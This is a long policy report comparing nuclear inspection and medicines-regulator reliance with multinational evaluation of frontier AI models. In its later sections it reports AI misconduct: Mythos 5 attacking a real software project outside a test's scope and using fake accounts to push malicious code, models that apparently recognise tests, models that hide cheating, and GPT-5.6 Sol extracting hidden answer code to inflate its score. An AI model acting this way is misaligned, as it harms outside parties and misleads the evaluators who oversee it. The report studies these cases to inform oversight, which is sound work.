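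Iran told the Agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme and stressed that the Agency must keep what it learns confidential. A government that expects to be bombed has some reason to fear that an inspector's notes could help the attacker, even if it is also hiding something.

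In 2023 the Agency lost the skills of the excluded inspectors, and its work probably got worse in ways that outsiders cannot measure. Replacing them with equally good inspectors from countries that Iran trusted would have helped. In 2025 and 2026 the Agency could no longer say where the uranium was because it had lost access, and no number of inspectors would have fixed that.

An AI developer that admits testers voluntarily has at least as much freedom to exclude people as Iran had in 2023. It could ask an institute to leave out a particular researcher, or stop returning that person's calls, and the institute would have no board to complain to. If only one or two institutes had people able to find a well-hidden flaw, excluding those people would be an easy way to weaken a test without refusing it. A developer would gain less from doing this if several countries had such people.

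### Euratom and ABACC

Two regions have their own inspectorates, which share the work with the IAEA. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, employs inspectors through the European Commission. They have authority over nuclear operators throughout the EU, and the Commission, unlike the IAEA, can penalise a company directly.

For years the two bodies often sent inspectors to the same plant to do much the same job. In 1992 they agreed to end this duplication by sharing equipment and laboratory work, training some inspectors together and, where possible, having one person do a task that had previously taken two. The IAEA kept the right to make its own measurements and draw its own conclusions, so the arrangement resembles what medicines regulators call reliance. The two have also jointly developed software for reviewing data from unattended monitors, and in the year to June 2025 the IAEA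 approved it for more than 20 additional facilities.

Brazil and Argentina had each run secretive enrichment programmes and mistrusted each other's. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) so that each country's inspectors could check the other's plants. Later that year the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that gave the IAEA its own right to inspect. Most of ABACC's inspectors come from the national nuclear bodies and work for it when needed, so its permanent staff is small.

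A small agency can still contribute new methods. ABACC helped develop a way to sample uranium gas by trapping it in alumina pellets, which are much safer to ship than the gas. The IAEA was field-testing the method in three countries in 2024 and 2025.

ABACC did not end every dispute about access. In 2004 Brazil hid parts of the centrifuges at its new Resende plant behind panels, citing commercial secrets, and the IAEA wanted to see more. They eventually agreed that inspectors could check the material going in and out while the machines stayed largely covered. Some AI developers may object to showing a government their models' inner workings for the same reason.

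Both regional bodies rest on unusual foundations that the national AI institutes lack. Euratom has a treaty that gives it real powers over companies, and ABACC joined two neighbours with programmes of similar size and equal reason to watch each other. The institutes' nearest equivalent to the 1992 agreement would be for two of them to divide a test and exchange the full records, with each government still reaching its own verdict.

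### What carries over to testing AI models

Most states benefit greatly from a single inspectorate. Few could train a team to search a foreign enrichment plant, and fewer still would be allowed in. The Agency gives them a professional check on their neighbours, made by people from 95 countries. They also get a vote in the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, which elects most of the Board that hears the results. In the year to June 2025, the Agency trained 358 people from 147 states, mostly to run their own national systems for accounting for nuclear material. Far fewer get deeper training, as the Agency's nine-month traineeship for young professionals has taken 191 people since 1983, fewer than five a year.

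The same inspectorate is also weakened by its dependence on a few states. When the United States and China pay late, posts stay empty. The International Atomic Energy Agency also had to ask a weapons state for sensitive measurements until it bought its own machine. Buying the machine cost much less than building 30 national inspectorates would have, and it is the step AI institutes could copy most easily. An institute that writes its own private tests of models' hacking ability can similarly check what others tell it, even if it uses AISI's software for everything else.

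One large difference between the two fields is that nuclear material has a natural unit. The Agency counts in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and it had 235,939 of them under safeguards in 2023. Two laboratories that measure the same uranium should get the same answer within known limits. AI evaluators have no such unit, and their scores depend on prompts, tools and token budgets.

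The contrast is weaker for undeclared material, because inspectors can't weigh what they haven't found. As in a dangerous-capability evaluation, finding nothing proves little. The Agency's strongest assurance is that a state has no secret nuclear activities. It gives this only after a wide review, and did so for 75 states for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). To decide where to look, the Agency works out how a state could get material for a weapon and how long each route would take. Experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped it define a standard secret plant for these estimates. This is close to a threat model, and governments wrote it together, which the AI institutes' Network has not yet managed to do.

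Inspections also rest on treaties. Iran is still legally bound to admit inspectors, and the Agency maintains that no state can suspend its agreement. This obligation has not gotten inspectors into the bombed sites, but it allowed the Board to find a breach and four governments to publicly press for a remedy. When the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI, the request broke no agreement between states, because none existed. An international AI agency would need a similar legal basis as well as staff.

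Nuclear methods change slowly enough for a central inspectorate to keep up. Los Alamos has taught the same basic measurements for more than four decades, although the instruments have improved. AISI, by contrast, raised its token limit per attempt from 2.5 million to 50 million within about a year, and its findings on one model were out of date within weeks. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking in about six months, which is the length of the IAEA's introductory course. An AI inspectorate that recruited and trained at the IAEA's pace would send out inspectors trained in outdated methods.

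Duplicate work is also more useful in AI evaluation than in nuclear inspection. The IAEA has to visit more than 1,300 places, so sending two teams to the same one usually wastes an inspector's time, which is why Euratom and the IAEA stopped doing it. Frontier models come from a handful of companies, and a good test of one model is useful to every country where people use that model. A second independent test of the same model takes little computing and might find what the first one missed.

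## What do medicines regulators gain and lose by relying on each other's reviews?

Euratom and the IAEA stopped sending two teams to do the same job, but medicines regulators still duplicate a great deal of work. A company that wants to sell a new drug worldwide needs approval from more than a hundred governments or regional bodies. The dossier can run to hundreds of thousands of pages, and few regulators employ enough chemists, toxicologists and statisticians to review it all themselves. Regulators have therefore spent decades working out how to use one another's reviews.

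### Reliance, recognition and work-sharing

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the term "reliance" for when a regulator gives weight to another regulator's assessment but makes its own decision and answers for it. Zambia did this in November 2025 with lenacapavir, an injection that protects people from HIV for six months. The American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had approved the drug in June, but Zambia's regulator could still have rejected it. According to WHO's annual report *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), the Zambian regulator approved it after 12 working days of review because it could draw on a trusted regulator's assessment.

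Recognition means that a regulator accepts another's decision as a sufficient basis for its own. In the EU, a company with a licence from one member state can ask others to recognise it. They must do so within 90 days unless they see a potential serious risk to public health. Some agreements cover only part of the work. The EU and the United States, for example, accept each other's inspections of most drug factories but decide separately which drugs to approve.

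In work-sharing, several regulators do one job together. In the Zazibona scheme, which began with Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, assessors from southern African countries review applications jointly and recommend a decision. Each country then decides for itself. The assessors recommended 12 products in 2025 and have recommended 211 since 2013.

Under Britain's International Recognition Procedure, which began in 2024, a company can use an approval from the United States, the EU, Japan, Switzerland, Canada, Australia or Singapore to get a faster British decision. Despite its name, the procedure is what WHO calls reliance, because the British regulator can still refuse approval.

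WHO supports reliance as a general principle in *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). It argues that a regulator that repeats less of others' work has more time for jobs that nobody abroad can do for it, such as monitoring side effects and overseeing local factories and distributors.

### Which regulators to trust

A regulator that relies on a bad assessment takes on its mistakes, so WHO grades regulators from level 1 to level 4. Its assessors look at how a country licenses products, inspects factories, tests samples, oversees clinical trials and watches for harm. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system, and level 4 means an advanced one that keeps improving. Kazakhstan reached level 3 in April 2026, which according to WHO (2026) means it can formally evaluate products before anyone imports them and respond quickly to safety problems afterwards. WebWire's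 *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, a reprint of a WHO statement, reports that in August Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3.

At the end of 2025, 62 of WHO's 194 member states had a regulator at level 3 or above, or on one of WHO's lists of trusted authorities. WHO had formally graded only 19 of the 62, and most of the others counted because they were on a list. Kazakhstan and Mozambique have since brought the total to 64, if no country has dropped out. So about two-thirds of the world's governments still lack a medicines regulator that WHO considers mature, decades after it started helping them to build one.

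The list of WHO Listed Authorities is the most demanding. To join it, a regulator must reach level 3 and then pass a separate evaluation of how well it performs in practice. By December 2025 the list had 41 authorities in 38 states. Most of these states belong to the European network, none is in Africa or Latin America, and Indonesia is the only one that is not rich. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom joined only in August 2025, according to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas.

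This list is replacing an older label, "stringent regulatory authority", which was based mainly on membership of a group formed by rich countries' regulators to harmonise their technical rules, so a regulator could not earn it by doing good work. During the changeover, WHO also keeps an interim *List of transitional WLAs*, which covers 56 countries and the EU system. A regulator can be listed for only certain products. China, India and Russia are listed for vaccines only, and Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania for medicines only. Regulators on the interim list have until the end of March 2027 to complete the evaluation, according to Devex.

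In 2026 WHO added a group of independent experts to advise whether the evidence supports each award. South Africa kept its level 3 status for vaccines after an extra assessment, so other regulators can see that a country might lose its grade.

### How much time reliance saves

The best-documented scheme is WHO's collaborative registration procedure, which began in 2013. It lets national regulators use existing assessments, most of them by WHO, which "prequalifies" medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests that UN agencies and aid funds buy for poorer countries. When a company applies to a national regulator under the procedure, the regulator receives the confidential assessment and inspection reports and aims to decide within 90 days. The reports are shared only if the company consents, a condition WHO (2018) states explicitly for the version that uses another trusted regulator's work.

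National regulators completed 198 registrations this way in 2025, bringing the total to 1,712. The table gives the share that met the 90-day target.

| Whose assessment the national regulator used | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | WHO's target for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's own | 58% | 69% | 53% | 60% |
| Another trusted regulator's | 35% | 46% | 67% | 40% |

Lenacapavir is an unusually favorable case. Governments and donors badly wanted the drug, and Zimbabwe approved it in 18 working days, almost as fast as Zambia. In 2025, nearly half of the products with a WHO assessment took longer than 90 days. The second row rests on few registrations (41 in 2025). For diagnostic tests, WHO gives an average of 71 days for 38 products.

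These figures show how fast the procedure is, but not how much time it saves, because WHO does not compare them with how long the same regulators took to review similar products without help, and companies choose which products to enter. The time saved is clearer for changes to drugs already on sale, such as a new factory or a longer shelf life. In pilot projects that companies ran with more than 77 regulators, most approvals came within six months, compared with several years by the usual route. That is a large difference, even if the companies picked easy changes.

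A reliance scheme also needs people to use it. WHO hoped for 35 vaccine registrations through the procedure in 2025 but got only one. That approval took 23 working days, and another 11 registrations were in progress at the end of the year.

Rich countries have their own schemes, such as Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019. A company submits a cancer drug to several regulators at about the same time, and their reviewers discuss it, but each country makes its own decision. FDA staff reported in *Clinical Cancer Research* in 2020 that regulators received 60 applications for 16 drugs or new uses in the first year and had approved 38. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at the partner agencies. The partners received their applications a median of 0.6 months after the FDA did. Companies often apply in smaller markets much later, so earlier applications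 may help patients more than faster reviews. But the FDA chose promising drugs for the project, there was no comparison group, and the median approval times are based on 18 American approvals and 20 elsewhere.

The Access Consortium of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland divides the work more thoroughly than Orbis. One agency may review the chemistry, another the animal studies and a third the clinical trials, and then they comment on each other's reports. This saves more specialist time, but fewer people read each part in full.

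Under its recognition procedure, Britain's medicines regulator promises to decide recent, straightforward cases within 60 days and others within 110. It approved more new drugs in 2025–26 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *MHRA touts uptick in approvals in 2025-2026 annual report*, but the increase could have causes other than the procedure.

### Two national teams and one committee

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has gone furthest in sharing the work of reviewing medicines among countries. National agencies supply most of its scientific assessors. Its committee on human medicines has one member from each EU country, one each from Iceland and Norway, and up to five others with special expertise.

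For each new drug, the committee appoints a rapporteur from one country to lead the assessment and a co-rapporteur from another. Their teams first assess the drug separately and report after about 80 days. The other members comment, and around day 120 the committee sends the company a list of questions. The committee adopts an opinion after at most 210 days of assessment, not counting the time the company takes to answer, and votes if its members cannot agree. The European Commission then turns the opinion into a decision that applies across the EU.

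Two teams, rather than 27, review each drug in detail, and a committee of nearly thirty countries can still challenge both reviews. Two teams are less likely than one to miss a flaw, although they read the same company's dossier and have often trained in the same methods. Since 2013 the rapporteur, who leads an assessment, has been able to form a team from several countries. A small agency that could not lead an assessment can therefore gain practice by contributing a statistician or a chemist, as well as voting on the committee.

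Brexit strained the EU's system of shared reviews. Britain's regulator had been one of the EMA's busiest assessors, and in 2018 the EMA had to find new rapporteurs for more than 370 medicines that British teams had overseen. It managed this because other national agencies already knew the procedure and had specialists to take over. The EMA coped less well with its own move from London. It lost many of its staff and suspended some work, including the publication of clinical data, which it did not restart for ordinary new medicines until 2023. Much of the difference is probably because the assessors were spread across many countries while the secretariat was in one city. The EU had two years' notice, so this was an easier test than a sudden withdrawal.

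WHO's prequalification work is similar but smaller. The group that assesses finished medicines has 31 experts from 20 countries, 15 of them African. So people from Botswana, Ethiopia and Uganda help write assessments that their own regulators may later rely on.

### What a second reviewer can catch

Thalidomide is the best-known example used to argue for independent review. The German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and other firms later sold it in dozens of countries, often for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA for approval, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency. By law at the time, the firm could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected repeatedly, because the safety evidence relied heavily on doctors'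 testimonials and included little about how the body absorbed the drug. After reading in a British journal that some patients had developed nerve damage, she asked for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus.

By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe limb defects, and Grünenthal, its German maker, had withdrawn it. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, some of them because the company seeking US approval had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors in a supposed trial.

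The thalidomide case is weaker evidence about reliance than people often suppose. Britain did not require anyone to review a drug's safety before sale, and West Germany did not require proof of safety, so in much of the world Kelsey was close to being the first reviewer rather than the second. Canada is a better comparison. Its regulator reviewed much the same evidence from the same firm and allowed the drug on the market in 1961. It also left thalidomide on sale for about three months after the German withdrawal. Canada and the United States both reviewed the drug, but only the United States saw the problem. An independent second review is meant to catch problems that another reviewer misses.

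A more recent disagreement concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. One of its two main trials found a small benefit and the other found none. The FDA approved it in June 2021, against the advice of its outside experts. Six months later the EMA's committee recommended refusal, and Japan asked for more data. The company discontinued the drug in 2024. If Europe had automatically recognised American approvals, the drug could have been sold there in the meantime.

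Recognition failed outright in the case of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. European governments let approved private bodies certify medical devices, and a certificate from any one of them allows a device to be sold throughout the EU. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified PIP's production. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. By then, hundreds of thousands of women in dozens of countries had them. TÜV correctly said that PIP had deceived it, but the countries that accepted its certificate were misled too. In 2000, FDA inspectors had visited the factory and found serious faults in how PIP made a different, saline-filled implant, and American sales ended that year.

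Repeating reviews also harms patients when it delays useful drugs. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many useful drugs had reached British patients years before American patients. The FDA did not approve the beta blocker propranolol for high blood pressure until 1976, long after British doctors had begun to use it. The same system produced both Kelsey's caution and this delay, and a country cannot know in advance whether its own review will protect patients or keep a useful drug from them.

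### When the trusted agency loses staff

In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, nearly a fifth of the agency's staff. It said the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors, but many of their support staff lost their jobs. Peter Marks, who ran the centre that reviews vaccines, also resigned under pressure and accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of wanting staff to confirm misinformation. Richard Pazdur, who had created Project Orbis, retired in December 2025, weeks after becoming head of the FDA's drug centre.

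Some reviews were delayed. The FDA told KalVista, a company with a treatment for a rare swelling disorder, that it would miss a June deadline because of heavy workload and limited resources, and approved the drug in early July. The agency still approved close to its usual number of new drugs that year. There is little clear evidence that the cuts harmed reviews in other countries.

That is only partly reassuring. Other regulators are waiting for each review, so they notice a late one at once, but they might not notice a worse one for years. An assessment done by an overstretched team or under political pressure can look much like a good one. WHO completed its evaluation of the FDA for the trusted list before the cuts. A regulator that relied only on the FDA would have had no quick way to tell whether the FDA's work had changed, while one that also read European assessments could at least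 have compared the two.

National regulators that rely on WHO's assessments depend on its budget as well as its competence. WHO's regulatory department lost 35 experienced people in 2025, after governments cut aid budgets. That year it prequalified 32 medicines, down from 48 in 2024, and 12 active ingredients, down from 21. It responded on time to 27% of the changes that vaccine makers reported, down from 72%. Fewer applications may explain some of the drop in approvals, and the department carried out more inspections (186, up from 152) and assessed a larger share of medicines within its own time limit. But 69 national regulators use WHO's assessments under the collaborative procedure, and most are in countries that would struggle to replace those assessments.

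### What a relying country still has to do

A regulator that relies on another's assessment still needs staff who can understand it. Twelve working days was enough in Zambia because its regulator already had people who could follow the arguments and ask about the gaps. WHO trained 1,978 regulators in 2025, and more than 40% of the training money went on learning at work, such as joint inspections or time with WHO's own assessors. Assessors learn mainly by doing assessments, so countries that rely on others for every difficult case may find it hard to keep staff with these skills.

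A country that relies on another's review also has to judge whether the conclusion fits local conditions. Regulators in temperate countries usually ask for shelf-life tests at 25°C, which are a poor guide to how long a tablet will last in a hot, humid country. The balance of benefit and risk can also differ. The US approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, in 1998, and its maker withdrew it the next year because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. That was a sensible decision in a country where rotavirus killed few children. In poorer countries the virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, and the vaccine would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused. But their governments did not want a vaccine that Americans had rejected, and replacements did not arrive until 2006.

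Finally, each country has to watch for harm after approval, because patients differ from place to place. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine occasionally causes a reaction in which the skin blisters and peels off. In 2004 researchers in Taiwan reported that all 44 patients they studied who had the reaction carried a particular gene variant, compared with 3% of patients who had taken the drug safely. The variant is common in parts of Asia and rare among Europeans, so reviewers in Washington or London could hardly have found the link in their own patients. The FDA changed its advice on the drug in 2007.

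Poorer countries are furthest behind in monitoring medicines after approval. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) reports that 46 countries in its region can assess the quality of medical products on shortened timelines, but only 25 regularly check all kinds of product on the market. WHO's global database received 3.2 million reports of suspected side effects in 2025, more than half from the Americas and under 3% from the African region, where about one person in seven lives. Faster approval makes this worse if it brings new drugs to places that could not detect a problem with them.

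In 2022 about 70 children in the Gambia died of kidney failure after taking syrups from an Indian manufacturer. Tests that WHO arranged found toxic industrial solvents in the syrups. The Gambia had no laboratory that could have checked them on arrival, and India's health ministry said that importing countries normally test such products before releasing them, so each government could assume that the other was checking. Officials at the ministry later disputed the contamination.

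### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drugs change slowly, through new factories and suppliers. The tablets Zambia approved in November contained the same molecule the FDA had reviewed months earlier, and most regulators receive the evidence in a common format, the Common Technical Document. AI models can change within weeks, as Mythos Preview did, so a foreign institute that took 90 days to consider AISI's report would often be judging a model that customers had stopped using. Zambia's 12 days would be quick enough, but only if the institute received the complete report.

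AI institutes that relied on each other would also have to trust each other's experiments, not only each other's judgement. A drug company pays for the clinical trials, under rules that regulators have largely agreed, and the regulators judge the evidence. AI institutes run the experiments themselves, often without agreed methods. The three institutes whose results differed on a school maths test could explain the gap only by comparing their code and the model's answers. An institute that relied on another's evaluation would need that level of detail far more often than a medicines regulator does.

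Secrecy is a harder problem for AI evaluators than for medicines regulators. Medicines regulators mainly protect trade secrets, and a company that wants to sell its drug has a strong incentive to let them share its file. The findings of an AI evaluation may be dangerous, for instance if they describe how a model helped with a weapon, so the tester's government could refuse to share them even if the developer consented.

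Medicines regulators also have much stronger legal powers than most AI institutes. A company that withholds its dossier cannot sell its drug, even in a small country, though it may decide that a small market is not worth the trouble. Most AI institutes can test a model only when its developer invites them. The September request from Washington could not have worked in the same way if Britain had been able to keep the models off its market until AISI had seen them.

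A country that refuses a drug protects its own patients, even if people elsewhere take it. Refusing an AI model gives much less protection, because a criminal abroad can use the model to attack a hospital in the country that refused it. A government that relies on a foreign evaluation of a model therefore also relies on the evaluator's country to act on the result.

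## What would be gained by having evaluators in more countries?

The European Medicines Agency gives each new drug to two national teams, partly because one may notice what the other missed. Many people who want more countries to test frontier models hope for the same benefit. Others worry more that the US or UK might stop testing, that neither government tests some languages well, or that other states have to take somebody else's results on trust. These arguments vary a good deal in strength, and the one about missed dangers is the easiest to quantify.

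### How many dangers a second team would catch

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and any one evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. If a second evaluator is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, both will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A third such evaluator would cut that to 0.8%.

In practice evaluators' mistakes are related. They may use the same faulty task, stop at the same token limit, or face a model that hides its ability from everyone. Engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment in nuclear plants, since one flood can disable every pump. They split the failure rate *p* into a share *b* that strikes all the units together and a remainder that strikes each unit separately. With *n* evaluators, the chance that all of them miss the danger is then roughly

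*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If half of the errors are common-cause errors (*b* = 0.5), two evaluators both miss the danger 0.1 + 0.1² = 11% of the time. Adding more evaluators can't bring this below 10%, because they would all share the common-cause errors.

| Share of errors that are common | One evaluator | Two | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | Almost 0 |
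| 25% | 20% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% | 10.1% | 10% |
| 75% | 20% | 15.3% | 15% | 15% |

These figures are only illustrative, since the 20% and the values of *b* are round numbers rather than measurements. The formula also assumes that the evaluators are equally good, that they all get the same access, that one warning is enough to make somebody act, and that nobody raises a false alarm. The last assumption makes large groups look better than they are. If ten independent evaluators each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models as dangerous, about 40% of harmless models would be flagged by at least one of them.

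Still, for a wide range of values, most of the benefit comes from the second evaluator, and after that, making the evaluators differ helps more than adding others. When the common share *b* is 0.5, going from two evaluators to ten lowers the risk by one percentage point, while keeping two and halving *b* lowers it by almost four. A country that brings its own tasks and its own way of eliciting a model's abilities could therefore add more than several countries that rerun AISI's tests.

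The formula does not require the second team to be foreign. A private firm or a rival agency in the same capital could do the job if it worked differently from the first. Having the second team in another country helps mainly against errors that come from politics, since two agencies under one government can receive the same instruction.

### Cases where two teams disagreed

Outside researchers have sometimes elicited much stronger performance from a model than its developer did. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an online critique of developers' own testing, describes hacking tests on which Meta's model did poorly until other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, raising the success rate on one set from 5% to 100%. The critic did not think the model was dangerous, but Meta was wrong to argue that its tests ruled the danger out. The critique also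 reports that the gap between METR's elicitation and Anthropic's was much larger than the improvement from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7. In both cases outside researchers tested after the developer, so the results support outside testing in general more clearly than testing by many governments.

In April 2026, CAISI, a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models. By DeepSeek's own figures, it roughly matched models that were two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score of 90%, against 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model got 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. On CAISI's set of difficult hacking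 tasks, it got an estimated 32%, against 46% for Opus 4.6. An institute that had only rerun the tests in DeepSeek's report would probably have agreed with DeepSeek.

AISI later tested the same model and put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. The two government figures do not strictly conflict, because CAISI's combines hacking with software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and the institutes set different token budgets. But a minister with only one figure would not know how much the estimate depends on such choices.

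AISI and Anthropic have also disagreed about what a result means. During AISI's hacking tests in July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and both organisations published investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the scope of the test, affecting real people or organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they differ on whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they could tell they were in a test. The public benefits from having both accounts.

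If newer models can recognise a test, more institutes will not help much, because a model that recognises tests in London will probably recognise them in Seoul too. Cheating is a similar problem, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit it when asked. An institute in any country would be misled if it trusted the final score.

### Inspect and the price of common methods

Adding evaluators in more countries helps only to the extent that their methods differ, yet much of the international work so far has gone into making methods alike. The main example is Inspect, testing software that AISI develops with Meridian Labs. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) counts more than 200 ready-made evaluations for Inspect and reports that AISI founded Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests, with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Several other national institutes use Inspect,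 as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope that Inspect will become the industry standard, which would make it cheaper for new testing firms to start.

The case for common methods is strong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that when assessors use different threat models, scoring rules and procedures, their results are hard or even meaningless to compare, and that small differences in how they run a test can change the outcome a lot. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that similar tests across regions would cut costs for companies operating in several of them. In 2024, shared code also let three institutes explain why their maths scores differed.

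When countries share an evaluation task, a fault in it affects every country's result. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes this problem in Inspect Evals, where automatic checks ran only basic tests and people had to check by hand that the harder agent tasks worked. The paper also suggests a shared database of trusted results, so that organisations would stop spending computing on scores that somebody else had already produced. That would save money, but a wrong score might go unchallenged for a long time, since fewer people would have a reason to run the test again.

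How much Inspect adds to common-cause error depends on which parts people share. Sharing the code that connects a model to its tools and records what happens probably does more good than harm, because the code is open, so many users can find its bugs, and a common record format lets one team check another's work. The tasks, the agent and the token budget have much more effect on what a model appears able to do. If every institute uses the built-in agent, they will all miss any danger that only a better agent would reveal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see a commercial advantage for Britain in a pool of people trained on the same software, but those people may also miss the same problems.

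A sensible compromise for a new institute might be to run a few common tests for comparison and spend most of its effort on tests that nobody else has. CAISI took a similar approach when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It repeated one public test to check that it had set the model up properly, then relied partly on its own hacking and programming tests. It could have gone further by using its own agent as well.

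### When a government stops testing or stops publishing

Spreading the capacity would also protect other countries if Washington or London changed policy. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers such as Japan, South Korea and the European states need enough capacity of their own to keep dependence on one supplier from becoming subordination, and it lists testing among the things they could do together. Both leading institutes have changed course within a few years. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in AISI's mandate in the institute's first 15 months, as the mandate narrowed from AI safety in general towards national security. It also argues that the American withdrawal from joint testing has left the Network's coordinating role increasingly nominal.

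The best evidence for this argument comes from the summer of 2026, when the American institute stopped publishing assessments of particular models. Britain's AISI continued to publish its work on cheating and on the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders could still read one government's findings. A third or fourth institute that published regularly would provide findings if AISI stopped too, and budget cuts in one country would matter less to the rest.

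Having evaluators in more countries would do much less to protect against a loss of access, because access still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. That may let the chosen evaluators see more, but the companies still set the terms. Early access is also scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on its use, and cannot run thorough tests before release. Unless the developer provides more capacity, adding a team to the same connection could leave every team with less.

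The value of evaluation skill without access to the best closed models depends on how far those models are ahead of open-weight ones. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium". As an example of dependence, it cites Anthropic's decision to extend Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June export order. A team that tests only open-weight models sees most of what matters if the premium is small, but has nothing current to test if it is large and growing. AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months for hacking, which suggests the premium is small for now, although a single new closed model could change that. The paper advises countries to seek leverage in the AI supply chain, which would do more than another institute to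 keep access open.

### Languages and local uses

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi who identifies risks in a local language or public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. The joint exercises support his point. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), who traced each of the ten members' roles in those exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, point out that no Indian institute was there to check the results in Telugu and Hindi, two of the languages in which automatic marking was least reliable. The lead institute ran the fraud tasks that Kenya wrote for the third exercise and scored them with its own instruments, so the people best placed to notice a wrong score had little control over the scoring.

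Adan and colleagues caution that the records do not show whether the division of work caused the scoring failures or whether Kenya chose its role. Canada, a rich country, has also run no models in any of the exercises on the public record, so poverty cannot fully explain why some countries run none.

Computing power is not the main obstacle either. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and rated two as highly independent. For one study, Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of grant-funded processing on high-end chips. SAfriSenti, a South African language benchmark, used university hardware and rented cloud computing, with no outside funding. A study of fetal ultrasound needed only one consumer graphics card, but its designers and analysts were in Barcelona, and the African co-authors were credited only with collecting images. The African teams that chose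 their own tests and controlled their own resources had the most freedom, though none of the benchmarking projects documented access to a model before its release.

One reply is that a central team can recruit native speakers without each country building an institute. The second joint exercise used a similar approach, and it exposed the faulty marking. Adan and colleagues would answer that the partners still could not decide what to test or repeat the tests later. They want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise.

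A more serious reply is that the value of local evaluators depends on the kind of test. The science of a virus doesn't change with language, so a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should use the language in which it works best, usually English. Testing in a weaker language can make a model look safer than it is, as the Farsi results in the third exercise did. Safeguards need testing in many languages, because an attacker can choose the one in which the safeguards are weakest. Local evaluators therefore have a lot to add on safeguards, fraud and everyday harms, and much less on whether a model could help make a weapon.

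### Governments that can read a result and act on it

A government that receives a test result needs somebody who knows what to ask about it. For example, in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of software task it could complete half of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement and relied on other evidence to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

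An official who had run agent tests would ask how the testers had treated cheating, instead of taking 11 hours as a fact about the model, as others might. Komaitis argues that a government cannot decide how its country should use AI if it relies entirely on the developers or on assessments produced elsewhere. Regulators learn to read assessments largely by doing them, although reading a report takes fewer people than writing one, as Zambia's medicines regulator showed with lenacapavir. This is a reason for each interested country to have a small team that regularly tests open-weight models, rather than its own copy of AISI.

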